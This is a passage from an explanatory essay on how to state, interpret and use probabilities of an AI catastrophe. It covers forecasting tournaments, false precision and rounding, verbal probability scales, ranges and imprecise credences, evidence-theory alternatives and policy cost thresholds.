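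But the tournament's results are no reason to trust one side over the other on extinction, because participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. One explanation is that worried and unworried participants mostly agreed about the near future. As Karger points out, a flat line and a curve that later shoots upward can look the same at the start, so forecasters on either side can be right about the first few years. Questions that look further ahead may separate the groups better. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

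Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check, because it takes many questions to tell small probabilities apart. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 independent events expects three of them to happen. If none do, her forecasts were probably too high, since that would happen only about 5% of the time if they were right. Testing forecasts of 0.1% in the same way would take about 3,000 events. Researchers can collect that many questions about ordinary accidents, but not about global catastrophes.

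Waiting for the outcome does little to show whose forecasts are better. If no AI catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, LEAP's experts will have given that outcome 99.7% and AIRO's models 99.53%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.002 in the experts' favour. Compared with a forecaster who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, the experts would still be favoured by a ratio of only about 1.1. The forecasts for 2100 will remain open for another 74 years, by which time most of today's forecasters will be dead, and nobody could score them after an extinction.

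The tournament's organizers tried to get around this by also paying people to predict what experts and superforecasters would say about extinction. Karger and his coauthors had earlier tested the method on short-range questions, dividing 1,500 people into three groups. One received no reward for accuracy, one was paid for being close to the truth, and one was paid for being close to superforecasters' answers. The last two groups did about equally well, and better than the first. The method therefore encourages people to think harder without having to wait for the outcome. But it works only as well as the group whose answers people are predicting, and a participant who thinks the superforecasters are wrong about extinction still earns the most by predicting their answer.

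## Stating the number without false precision

AIRO's models estimate a 12.3% chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Nobody can tell a 12.3% risk of such an event from a 12% risk, so the decimal is an example of false precision, which means reporting finer distinctions than the evidence or the forecaster can support.

A falsely precise number can still be roughly right. If 12% is the best estimate anyone could make from today's evidence, 12.3% is very close to it, even though the decimal is useless. By contrast, Titotal's friend gave Yellowstone a 5% chance of erupting, which was suitably round but about 700 times too high.

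*Communicating Uncertainty* reports that some experts avoid stating how uncertain they are because they think doing so conveys more precision than is warranted. But vague wording can be misread. In 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a planned invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. In their report to President Kennedy, the Chiefs described the plan only as having "a fair chance of success" (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*). The report's author thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favorable.

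### How much accuracy rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues measured how much vagueness reduces accuracy, using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 forecasters answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge that", which mean only that something is more likely than not. Three bins correspond to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a scale of words such as "unlikely" and "very likely".

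The table gives the median increase in the Brier score, for which higher is worse.

| Rounded into | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Trained, working in groups | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bins | 22% | 10% | 30% | 142% |
| 3 bins | 7% | 4% | 11% | 55% |
| 7 equal bins | 1.2% | 0.2% | 2.4% | 10% |

Most people therefore lost a lot of accuracy with two bins and very little with seven. The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their errors were small to begin with. If a forecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, her penalty is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven bins, raises the penalty to 0.005, about 13 times as much but still tiny.

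The average superforecaster could use about 11 bins before further detail stopped making a detectable difference. Eleven equal bins are each about nine percentage points wide, so the study doesn't show that superforecasters can tell 12% from 13%. Working in a team and an hour of probability training were each associated with using more bins successfully, while education and skill with numbers made little difference.

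Nearly all the panel estimates of AI catastrophe would fall into the lowest of the seven bins, 0% to 14%. LEAP's 0.3%, 2% and 5% and AIRO's 12.3% would all become 7%. In the tournament, rounding the most extreme forecasts in this way improved the median score for all forecasters by 0.5%, which suggests that many people who gave answers near 0% or 100% were overconfident. The same rounding made superforecasters' scores 32% worse. Precise low estimates are therefore worth keeping when they come from people who are good at estimating small risks, but nobody has been able to check who is good at estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe.

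These results may not apply to distant catastrophes for other reasons too. The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether precision helps over several years. Their participants could follow the news, revise their answers and learn from questions that had closed. Someone forecasting 2100 can follow the news, but she won't find out whether she was right. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, so much finer distinctions in an estimate like his may mean little. The Brier score also barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1% when the event doesn't happen, even though the first probability is ten times the second.

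### Rounding by odds

A difference of two percentage points is minor at 10% but large at 0.1%. Going from 10% to 12% increases the odds by about a quarter, while going from 0.1% to 2.1% multiplies them by about 21. Rounding every estimate to the nearest 5% therefore loses little information about a 43% risk but nearly all of it about a 1% risk, which rounds to 0%.

*Precision of Sets of Forecasts* proposes measuring precision in bits instead of percentage points, where one bit corresponds to doubling or halving the odds. A commenter on the proposal describes testing a forecaster's precision by shifting each forecast's odds up or down by a small random factor and seeing how much the scores worsen. If the scores hardly change, the forecaster's finer distinctions weren't adding much.

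A simple scale for rounding by odds is 0.1%, 0.3%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 25% and 50%, on which each step roughly triples the odds. It continues symmetrically above 50%, because moving from 90% to 99% changes the odds by the same factor as moving from 10% to 1%. The scale is coarse enough to round both 2% and 5% to 3%. A forecaster with reason to distinguish those two should use smaller steps, such as doubling the odds.

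This scale doesn't include zero. Rounding 0.4% to 0.5% raises the odds by a quarter, but rounding it to zero treats a small risk as impossible. Suppose a forecaster with a 0.4% credence sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. Her credence should rise to about 7%. If she had first rounded to zero, it would stay at zero, because multiplying zero odds by any likelihood ratio gives zero. Rounding to zero also distorts estimates of expected harm. A 0.4% chance of losing 800 million people is an expected loss of 3.2 million lives, but rounding the probability to the nearest percent makes the expected loss zero.

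People often round to the ends of the scale. In the tournament, 19% of forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. Friedman and colleagues had to change these to 1% and 99% before they could apply a logarithmic scoring rule, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens.

### Numbers, words and confidence ratings

A forecaster with a credence of 12% can report it in several ways.

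| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded figure | 12% | Doesn't show how firmly she holds it |
| Approximation | About 1 in 10 | "About" could allow for 8% or 30% |
| Range | 6% to 21% | Could describe several kinds of uncertainty |
| Words | Unlikely | Readers attach very different numbers to the word |
| Likelihood and confidence | 12%, based on weak evidence | Readers may confuse the two ratings |

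The best-known official scale of words comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define seven terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
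| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The guidance tells scientists not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, which is the mistake people make when they answer "50%" because they have no idea. It also recommends a numerical range over these terms when there is enough information to give one.

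On this scale, a 12% risk and a 30% risk are both "unlikely". Other organizations define the same words differently. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested a US intelligence standard on 924 people. In that standard, "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. An intelligence analyst could therefore call a 12% risk "very unlikely", while a climate scientist could not.

Readers often miss the official meaning of terms like "very likely". *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a study in which almost 11,000 people in 25 samples read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the intended probabilities. In every sample, readers placed the terms closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. One group could refer to the IPCC's table, while the other saw the numbers inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Verma,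 Howgego and Padma report that 27% of readers with the table understood the terms correctly, compared with 40% of those who saw the numbers in the text, so most readers got the meaning wrong even with the numbers in front of them. Budescu told them that people may have let their own opinions about the events affect their answers. Readers with strong opinions about AI could easily do the same.

Words are especially risky for small probabilities, because readers tend to infer a higher probability than the writer meant. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reviews health studies in which people took "rare" to mean 10% on average. A forecaster who calls a 0.3% risk "rare" could leave her readers with an estimate about 30 times too high.

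Broad categories are more useful for comparing very different risks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats from pandemics to cyber attacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. The grid is enough to set priorities, but it hides any change within a category.

The IPCC has a separate scale for confidence, which runs from very low to very high and depends on the quality of the evidence and how much experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues say confidence should not be read as a probability. Under their rules, scientists should give a likelihood only if their confidence in it is high or very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should say so and give neither a likelihood nor a confidence level.

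An AI catastrophe would fall under that last rule, so scientists following the IPCC's method would report "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no number. That avoids false precision, but a government deciding how much to spend on prevention couldn't tell whether the scientists thought the risk was 0.01% or 30%. Wilson and colleagues report some consensus among risk scientists for giving a probability and rating the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. "12%, based on weak knowledge" is more useful to that government, as long as readers understand that "weak" describes the evidence and not the size of the risk.

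Even professionals confuse probability with confidence. A 2017 US intelligence assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election included a scale of probability words, but Friedman and colleagues point out that its main judgments didn't use them. Two agencies had "high confidence" that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win, and a third had "moderate confidence". A reader can't tell whether the third agency thought this less likely, or equally likely but on weaker evidence. In *Confident, likely, or both?*, Janzwood notes criticism that IPCC scientists applied their likelihood and confidence scales inconsistently and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear.

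### Resilience

Two people can give the same probability but differ greatly in how easily they would change it. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has an unknown bias, with every bias equally plausible. The probability of heads on the next toss is 50% for both, and a person should accept the same bets on either. If both then land heads ten times in a row, the probability for the fair coin is still 50%, because it was already known to be fair. For the other coin, Laplace's rule gives (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92%.

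A credence is more resilient the less it is expected to change as more evidence comes in. The 50% for the fair coin is highly resilient, unlike the 50% for the unknown coin. Most credences in an AI catastrophe are more like the one for the unknown coin, because a few years of evidence about how AI systems behave could change them a lot.

Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that forecasters should say how much their estimate might change with further thought, instead of rounding it to signal doubt. If a forecaster's best guess is 37%, replacing it with "roughly 40%" or "fairly unlikely" loses information. She should say 37% and add, for example, that an hour's thought could raise or lower it by a factor of two. Her audience then knows how uncertain she is, which "roughly" doesn't convey.

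Lewis also worries that rounding errors build up in later calculations. If a charity's estimate of the benefit of preventing a famine depends on a 12% risk, rounding that to 10% lowers the estimate by a sixth. He thinks the last digit can be worth keeping even when the forecaster can't reliably tell 42% from 43%, because her guess may still tend in the right direction. On this view, the 11 bins in the tournament study reflect what the researchers could detect with limited data, and finer distinctions may still have had value.

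The main objection is that audiences hear only the number. A stranger who hears "12.4%" may assume the speaker has a sophisticated model and trust her more than a real expert who says "maybe one in ten". Qualifications also disappear when other people repeat a forecast. Hubinger's "more than 10%" became "10%" in the headline of Maxwell's article. If journalists drop two words, they are unlikely to keep a sentence about how far the estimate might move after more research.

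Lewis replies that if people will fix on whatever number they hear, it should be the most accurate one available, though he accepts that rounding sometimes communicates better. For a catastrophe in 2100, the objection seems stronger than his reply, because replacing 12.4% with 12% loses almost nothing and removes a misleading sign of expertise. But his argument is a good reason to keep the unrounded figure for calculations and tracking changes. A forecaster who always rounds to the nearest 10% could move from 6% to 14% over several years without changing her published number.

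### What a range can mean

Forecasters often give a range, such as "5% to 20%", to show that they are unsure. This can mean at least three different things.

The range may show disagreement between forecasters. The spread across AIRO's four models is an example, although each model produced a single number. More research by one forecaster wouldn't necessarily narrow such a range, since the others might not change their minds.

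A range may instead show how far one person expects her credence to move. If she says 10% today but could imagine saying 5% or 20% after a month of study, the range describes how resilient her credence is. She needs to state what study or events the range assumes, because a month of reading might change her credence much less than ten years of watching AI develop.

A range may also describe uncertainty about a physical chance, as with a coin of unknown bias. A forecaster might think the chance of AI catastrophe is 5% if companies cooperate on safety and 20% if they race, but not know which they will do. Her range describes how dangerous the world might be, and she can still average over it to get one credence. Some people also use a range because they think no single number represents their credence.

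When Hinton gave 10% to 20%, he could have meant any of these except disagreement with other people. A reader who needs one figure also has to choose how to average the two ends of a range. For a range of 1% to 20%, the ordinary midpoint is 10.5%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 5%. Forecasters can avoid both problems by giving a best estimate along with the range and saying what the range covers.

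### Turning "12.3% by 2100" into a full statement

Suppose a forecaster reads the figure "12.3% by 2100" and the reasons that AIRO's models submitted, then adopts the number as her own credence. Before she can state it properly, she has to find out what the figure leaves out.

She first states that the Forecasting Research Institute obtained the figure on September 10, 2026, for a global catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the population and has AI as its proximate cause. She then adds the five-year window that the institute uses for its expert panel, to exclude harm spread over many decades.

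Next she removes the decimal. Rounding to 12% lowers the odds by about 3%, and rounding to 10% lowers them by about a fifth. Both changes are small compared with the gap between AIRO's figure and the expert panel's 5%, but 12% is closer to the original figure and no harder to understand.

To say what would change her mind, she needs to name something people can observe, and AI progress is a good candidate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its median expert gives a catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI only assists human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. AIRO's models also gave a catastrophe by 2030 a higher probability, by a factor of about 1.4, on the assumption that AI would advance faster over the next six months than each model had forecast.

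The forecaster keeps the experts' fivefold difference but applies it to her own higher estimate, giving 4% for slow progress and 20% for rapid progress. These have to fit her overall number. If she gives each scenario a 40% chance, and puts the risk at 12% in the remaining cases, the total is (0.4 × 4%) + (0.4 × 20%) + (0.2 × 12%) = 12%. Her full statement could then read:

> As of September 2026, I think there is about a 12% chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that starts before the end of 2100 and kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years. I worry mainly because AI may become able to overpower people before anyone knows how to control it reliably. I don't go higher because killing that many people is difficult, and smaller disasters would probably lead governments to act first. The evidence is weak, and another month of research could easily halve or double my odds,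 moving my estimate to about 6% or 21%. I expect to lower it to about 4% if AI progress is slow until 2030, or raise it to about 20% if progress is rapid.

The event and deadline are in the same sentence as the number, because a journalist may quote only that sentence. The rest lets a reader disagree with a particular assumption, not just with the 12%. Someone who thinks governments would ignore smaller disasters, for example, can see why her own estimate should be higher.

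## Whether a single probability is the right thing to state

Some critics think a forecaster shouldn't give a single probability, such as 12%, for an AI catastrophe, however carefully she words it. Some want governments to ignore such numbers. Others agree that people need a way to express uncertainty about AI, but would replace the number with a range or with separate figures for the evidence on each side.

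### The case against using these numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in detail that governments should not act on forecasts of AI extinction. They accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't mind such forecasts as an academic exercise. But in a liberal democracy, they argue, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly must therefore give them a reason, and a forecaster's number does not count as one. If two academics announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence.

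Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a skeptic. She can point to similar past cases, deduce the risk from a theory they both trust, or ask the skeptic to rely on her judgment.

Past cases work well for estimating risk in car insurance, where the estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts as similar. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

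Astronomers can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impact frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. They also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI researchers have no comparable theory. Some have estimated how much computing a human-level system needs by assuming that it must match the brain, but even with a correct estimate, they wouldn't know whether people could control the system.

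The remaining basis for a probability is the forecaster's judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the most worried quarter of AI experts put extinction from AI at 12% or more, while the least worried quarter of superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times lower. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' written reasons and found speculation rather than quantitative models.

A good record on other questions doesn't show which forecasters to trust, because ordinary scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it exactly, while the other does the same except when it is below 1%, and then reports 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better using a logarithmic scoring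 rule, and about a trillion using the Brier score.

Those totals are high because they come from average scores over all questions, and only 1 question in 100 involves a risk below 1%. Researchers could instead look only at the events to which the second forecaster gives a 1% chance, and count how many happen. About 3,000 such events would usually be enough to reveal the exaggeration, but this would test people only on ordinary accidents.

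### Replies

Defenders of forecasting answer that governments can't avoid judging likelihood by refusing to use numbers. Someone who calls a risk "negligible" has also made a forecast, in a form that is harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor make such judgments themselves. They write that Lina Khan's 15% estimate is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would be comfortable calling optimistic, which implies a figure of around 0.015%.

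Numbers also let people follow a changing situation. On Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, while some commentators were still ruling it out. But new evidence on that question arrived almost daily. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind about AI extinction, so they suspect that forecasts mostly reflect the beliefs people started with.

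A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replies that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but that is also a claim about an unprecedented event, with no reference class or trusted theory to support it. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. This principle is about how governments should act when nobody knows the risk, and it gives no reason to think the risk is low. Someone who believes that AI companies are endangering everyone else without permission would put the burden on the companies.

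The argument is most convincing against a number given without reasons. Carlsmith's 5% comes with six premises, and a skeptic who rejects one of them can work out how much the total should change. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence so that policymakers can judge whether the justification is good enough.

### What critics added in 2026

Hubinger's post prompted more criticism in September and October 2026, much of it repeating the earlier argument. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor and calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She also misstates Hubinger's deadline as 2030.

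A newer complaint is that a number gives its speaker authority. Gold grants that credences can help people compare and update their beliefs, but he thinks that when a senior Anthropic scientist says "10%", most non-technical people, including journalists, assume it is an expert estimate. He asks researchers to explain the dangers publicly without putting a probability on them. Shendruk likewise thinks such estimates rest on the speaker's reputation when they should rest on data. But "AI could kill everyone" carries the same authority when the same person says it, and readers can't tell whether he means 0.1% or 60%.

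Shendruk also rejects pooled forecasts, because she thinks many baseless numbers only make "a single baseless number". Pooling did make the tournament's forecasts more accurate, but it cancels only the errors that forecasters don't share, and they shared many of their errors about AI progress. She also worries that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI is already causing. The AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,600 reports of harms and near misses, including a scam that used faked videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Such talk may well have this effect, but it could do so whether Hubinger's number is right or wrong.

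Harford (2026) objects in *The problem with P(doom)* that even an accurate forecast can fail to help with a decision. This objection owes less to the 2024 essay than the others do. Harford retells the story of a large computer maker whose planners forecast the world's total demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still useless, because the company made mainframes and needed to know whether people would do their computing on mainframes or on laptops and game consoles. Likewise, a government can't tell from a 12% risk of catastrophe whether to protect power grids, watch for engineered diseases or regulate AI companies, even if the forecaster has a flawless record. Forecasters therefore have a reason to publish the scenarios and steps behind an estimate, since those show where someone could intervene.

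### Sets of probabilities

Some philosophers agree that the evidence doesn't favor 12% over 11% or 20%, and conclude that a rational person should hold a set of probabilities. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, explains the motivation with three urns of 100 marbles. The first holds 50 black marbles and 50 white. The second holds only black and white marbles, in unknown proportions. The third holds marbles of unknown colors. The probability of drawing a black marble from the first urn is 50%. The philosopher James Joyce thinks that anyone who gives an exact probability for either of the others is acting as if she had information she lacks, and that she should instead keep every probability compatible with her evidence.

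The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests picturing the set of credences as a committee whose members each have one exact credence and update it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the members' credences in an AI catastrophe range from 1% to 50%, and all of them agree that some new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2. The lowest odds go from 1:99 to 2:99 and the highest from 1:1 to 2:1, so the new range is about 2% to 67%. Every member's credence has risen, but the range has also widened. As long as the members agree on likelihood ratios, the highest odds will stay 99 times the lowest. The credences come close together in percentage points only when strong evidence pushes them all toward 0% or 100%. For example, a likelihood ratio of 1/1,000 would change the original range to about 0.001% to 0.1%.

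Someone who knows nothing about a question might start with every probability between 0 and 1 instead of a single one. If they then update each of these probabilities separately, no amount of evidence narrows the range. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000, for example, raises a probability of about one in a million to 0.1%, and every other value between 0 and 1 is likewise reached from some lower starting point. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

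Joyce accepts the result. In a passage Vallinder quotes, Joyce says that "a prerequisite for learning is to have prior views" about how data should change one's beliefs, and that a completely ignorant person has none.

A narrower starting range can also fail to narrow as evidence comes in, as Vallinder proves for a coin of unknown bias. Suppose the members' initial credences in heads run from 10% to 90%, and the coin then lands heads 500 times in 1,000 flips. One member may start at 15%, as firmly as 6,000 earlier flips would justify. The new flips move that credence only to (900 + 500) / 7,000, or 20%. If the set includes members with firm enough initial credences, the updated credences will still cover every value from 10% to 90%. Limiting that firmness solves the problem. If no member starts out firmer than 100 flips would justify, the range shrinks to about 46% to 54%.

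But the limit of 100 flips doesn't come from the evidence. Vallinder argues that Joyce can't add such limits without giving up his reason for using sets, and that without them belief inertia affects almost everything a person believes. Other philosophers disagree. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that a large class of sets avoids the problem, and Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes rules for the set as a whole instead of for each member. A forecaster who starts with a range of 1% to 50% can learn, since evidence moves both ends. But she had to choose those ends, and the evidence doesn't single out 1% and 50% any more than it singles out 12%.

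### Choosing bets with a range

People also need to make decisions with their credences. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that ranges can't guide choices sensibly. Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow is the range 10% to 80%. She knows that she will get two offers, one immediately after the other:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
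| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. A person with a single credence should take A if her credence is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so she will always take at least one. For the person with the range, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50, and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. If she may refuse any bet whose expected value could be positive or negative, she may refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5. A government could do something similar by rejecting one policy because the risk from AI might be low, then rejecting another because it might be high, even though adopting both was sure to be worthwhile.

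Elga considers several ways the bettor could avoid this problem. She could bet on the midpoint of her range, 45%, but then she has to put an exact price on every bet, which the range was meant to avoid. She could narrow her range to 60% to 80% after refusing A, but refusing a bet gives her no evidence about the weather. Or she could plan to take B if she refuses A. Elga replies that if she cares only about money, B has the same possible gains and losses whatever she did before, so her earlier refusal can't make it irrational to turn B down.

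In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that his argument does not rule out one decision rule. Under this rule, a person chooses the option whose lowest possible expected value is highest. If she knows that both bets are coming, she will take both, because that guarantees $5. But the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with ranges of probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices.

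Elga thinks a perfectly rational person has exact credences, but he allows that two such people might have different ones on the same evidence. So even if he is right, it doesn't follow that 12% is the only reasonable answer.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes another alternative for policymakers, drawn from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. He thinks a single probability hides how much of an answer comes from evidence and how much from ignorance.

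Imagine a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. She can describe the chance of rolling a star in three ways:

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Weight of evidence for a star: one side certainly has one | 1/6 |
| Plausibility | What remains after subtracting the evidence against: four sides could have one | 4/6 |
| Probability | Share of stars among the sides she has seen | 1/3 |

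Belief in a claim and Belief in its opposite can add up to less than 1. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her accusation supports 80% Belief in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because if she is unreliable, it isn't evidence either way.

Lohn writes an expert's view of a catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: the expert's certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is *C*, and Plausibility is *C* + *I*. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out ignorance and calculates *C* / (*C* + *N*), which is 1/3 for the die.

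He applies this to a study in which a group worried about AI gave extinction by 2100 a 25% chance and a group of skeptics gave it 0.1%. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 250, but the groups could have had exactly the same Belief:

| | Triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability by Lohn's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50% | 0.1% |
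| Worried group | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

In that case the two groups would agree about the evidence for extinction and disagree only about the evidence against it. These triplets are hypothetical, since nobody asked the participants for them. Lohn thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs differed. The worried group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

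The conversion to a probability is the weakest part of the proposal. An expert with the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] admits to knowing almost nothing, yet Lohn's formula gives her a probability of 25%, the same as an expert with [0.25, 0.75, 0], who has no ignorance. Swapping her first two numbers would raise her probability to 75%. With no evidence on either side, the formula divides zero by zero.

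Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes instead gives 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%. Lohn notes that from a Bayesian perspective, ignorance effectively means starting at 50%, and such weak evidence should barely change that estimate. But an even split is the principle of indifference again, so the answer depends on how someone lists the outcomes. This conversion puts the skeptics in the table at about 25% and the worried group at about 50%, reducing the 250-fold disagreement to a factor of two. The triplet therefore can't determine a probability until someone decides how to treat the ignorance, which may make up most of the triplet for AI.

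### Combining two experts

Similar choices affect how evidence theory combines opinions. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. An analyst has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they represent ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe. The combined evidence then fails to support catastrophe only if both experts are ignorant, so the combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 32%.

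If the remaining 85% and 80% represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% and on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%. The other 29% is the weight on which they conflict. Dempster's rule, a standard method, removes the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives 3 / (3 + 68) = 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief stays at 3%. Lohn also shows what happens if the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable and treats the other 70% as ignorance.

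| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

If someone starts at 50% and treats two experts' probabilities of 15% and 20% as independent evidence, Bayes' rule gives a combined probability of 4.2%, lower than either expert's. The experts' odds, 3 to 17 and 1 to 4, are used as likelihood ratios, and multiplying them gives odds of 3 to 68. Both ratios are below 1, so each opinion counts as evidence against catastrophe.

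The result depends mostly on the 50% starting point. Suppose instead that both experts started at 5%, and separate discoveries raised one to 15% and the other to 20%. Their likelihood ratios are then about 3.4 and 4.75, and someone who starts at 5% and learns of both discoveries should end at about 46%. If the experts have only read the same articles, their opinions aren't independent and shouldn't be multiplied. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling here. When the experts have no ignorance, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives about 17%.

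Lohn calls the variety of rules and results an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts would still be guessing, and that they have less practice estimating Belief than probability. He defends the approach more as a way to think and communicate clearly than as a way to be accurate. He advises asking experts for a probability, as now, and also asking how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. The answers would be useful even to a government that never used Dempster's rule, because they show whether a 10% comes from substantial evidence on both sides or from very little on either.

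Lohn also thinks high Plausibility might motivate more aggressive policy. High Plausibility alone shouldn't, because even a far-fetched claim has a Plausibility of 100% when nobody has evidence against it.

### When the exact number matters

Officials don't need to know whether a risk is 11% or 12% if they would make the same decision either way. Suppose a policy removes a share *r* of the risk and costs *c*, measured as a share of the harm that the catastrophe would do. It is better than doing nothing if the risk is above *c* / *r*. The table shows three imaginary policies:

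| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Better than nothing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency planning | 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Licensing and testing | 1% | 50% | 2% |
| Worldwide halt | 18% | 90% | 20% |

In the table, planning and licensing are worth adopting at both the LEAP experts' 5% and AIRO's 12%, but a halt is not. Every policy is worth adopting at Soares's 77%, and none is at Thorstad's 1 in 5 million. A disagreement between 1% and 3% would matter for licensing, so research that could settle it would be worth funding.

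A government that can't agree on a single probability can look for a policy that does acceptably across the whole range. The next table adds each policy's cost to the remaining risk, both again expressed as a share of the catastrophe's harm.

| Policy | If the risk is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0% | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| Emergency planning | 0.9% | 9.0% | 45.0% |
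| Licensing and testing | 1.5% | 6.0% | 26.0% |
| Worldwide halt | 18.1% | 19.0% | 23.0% |

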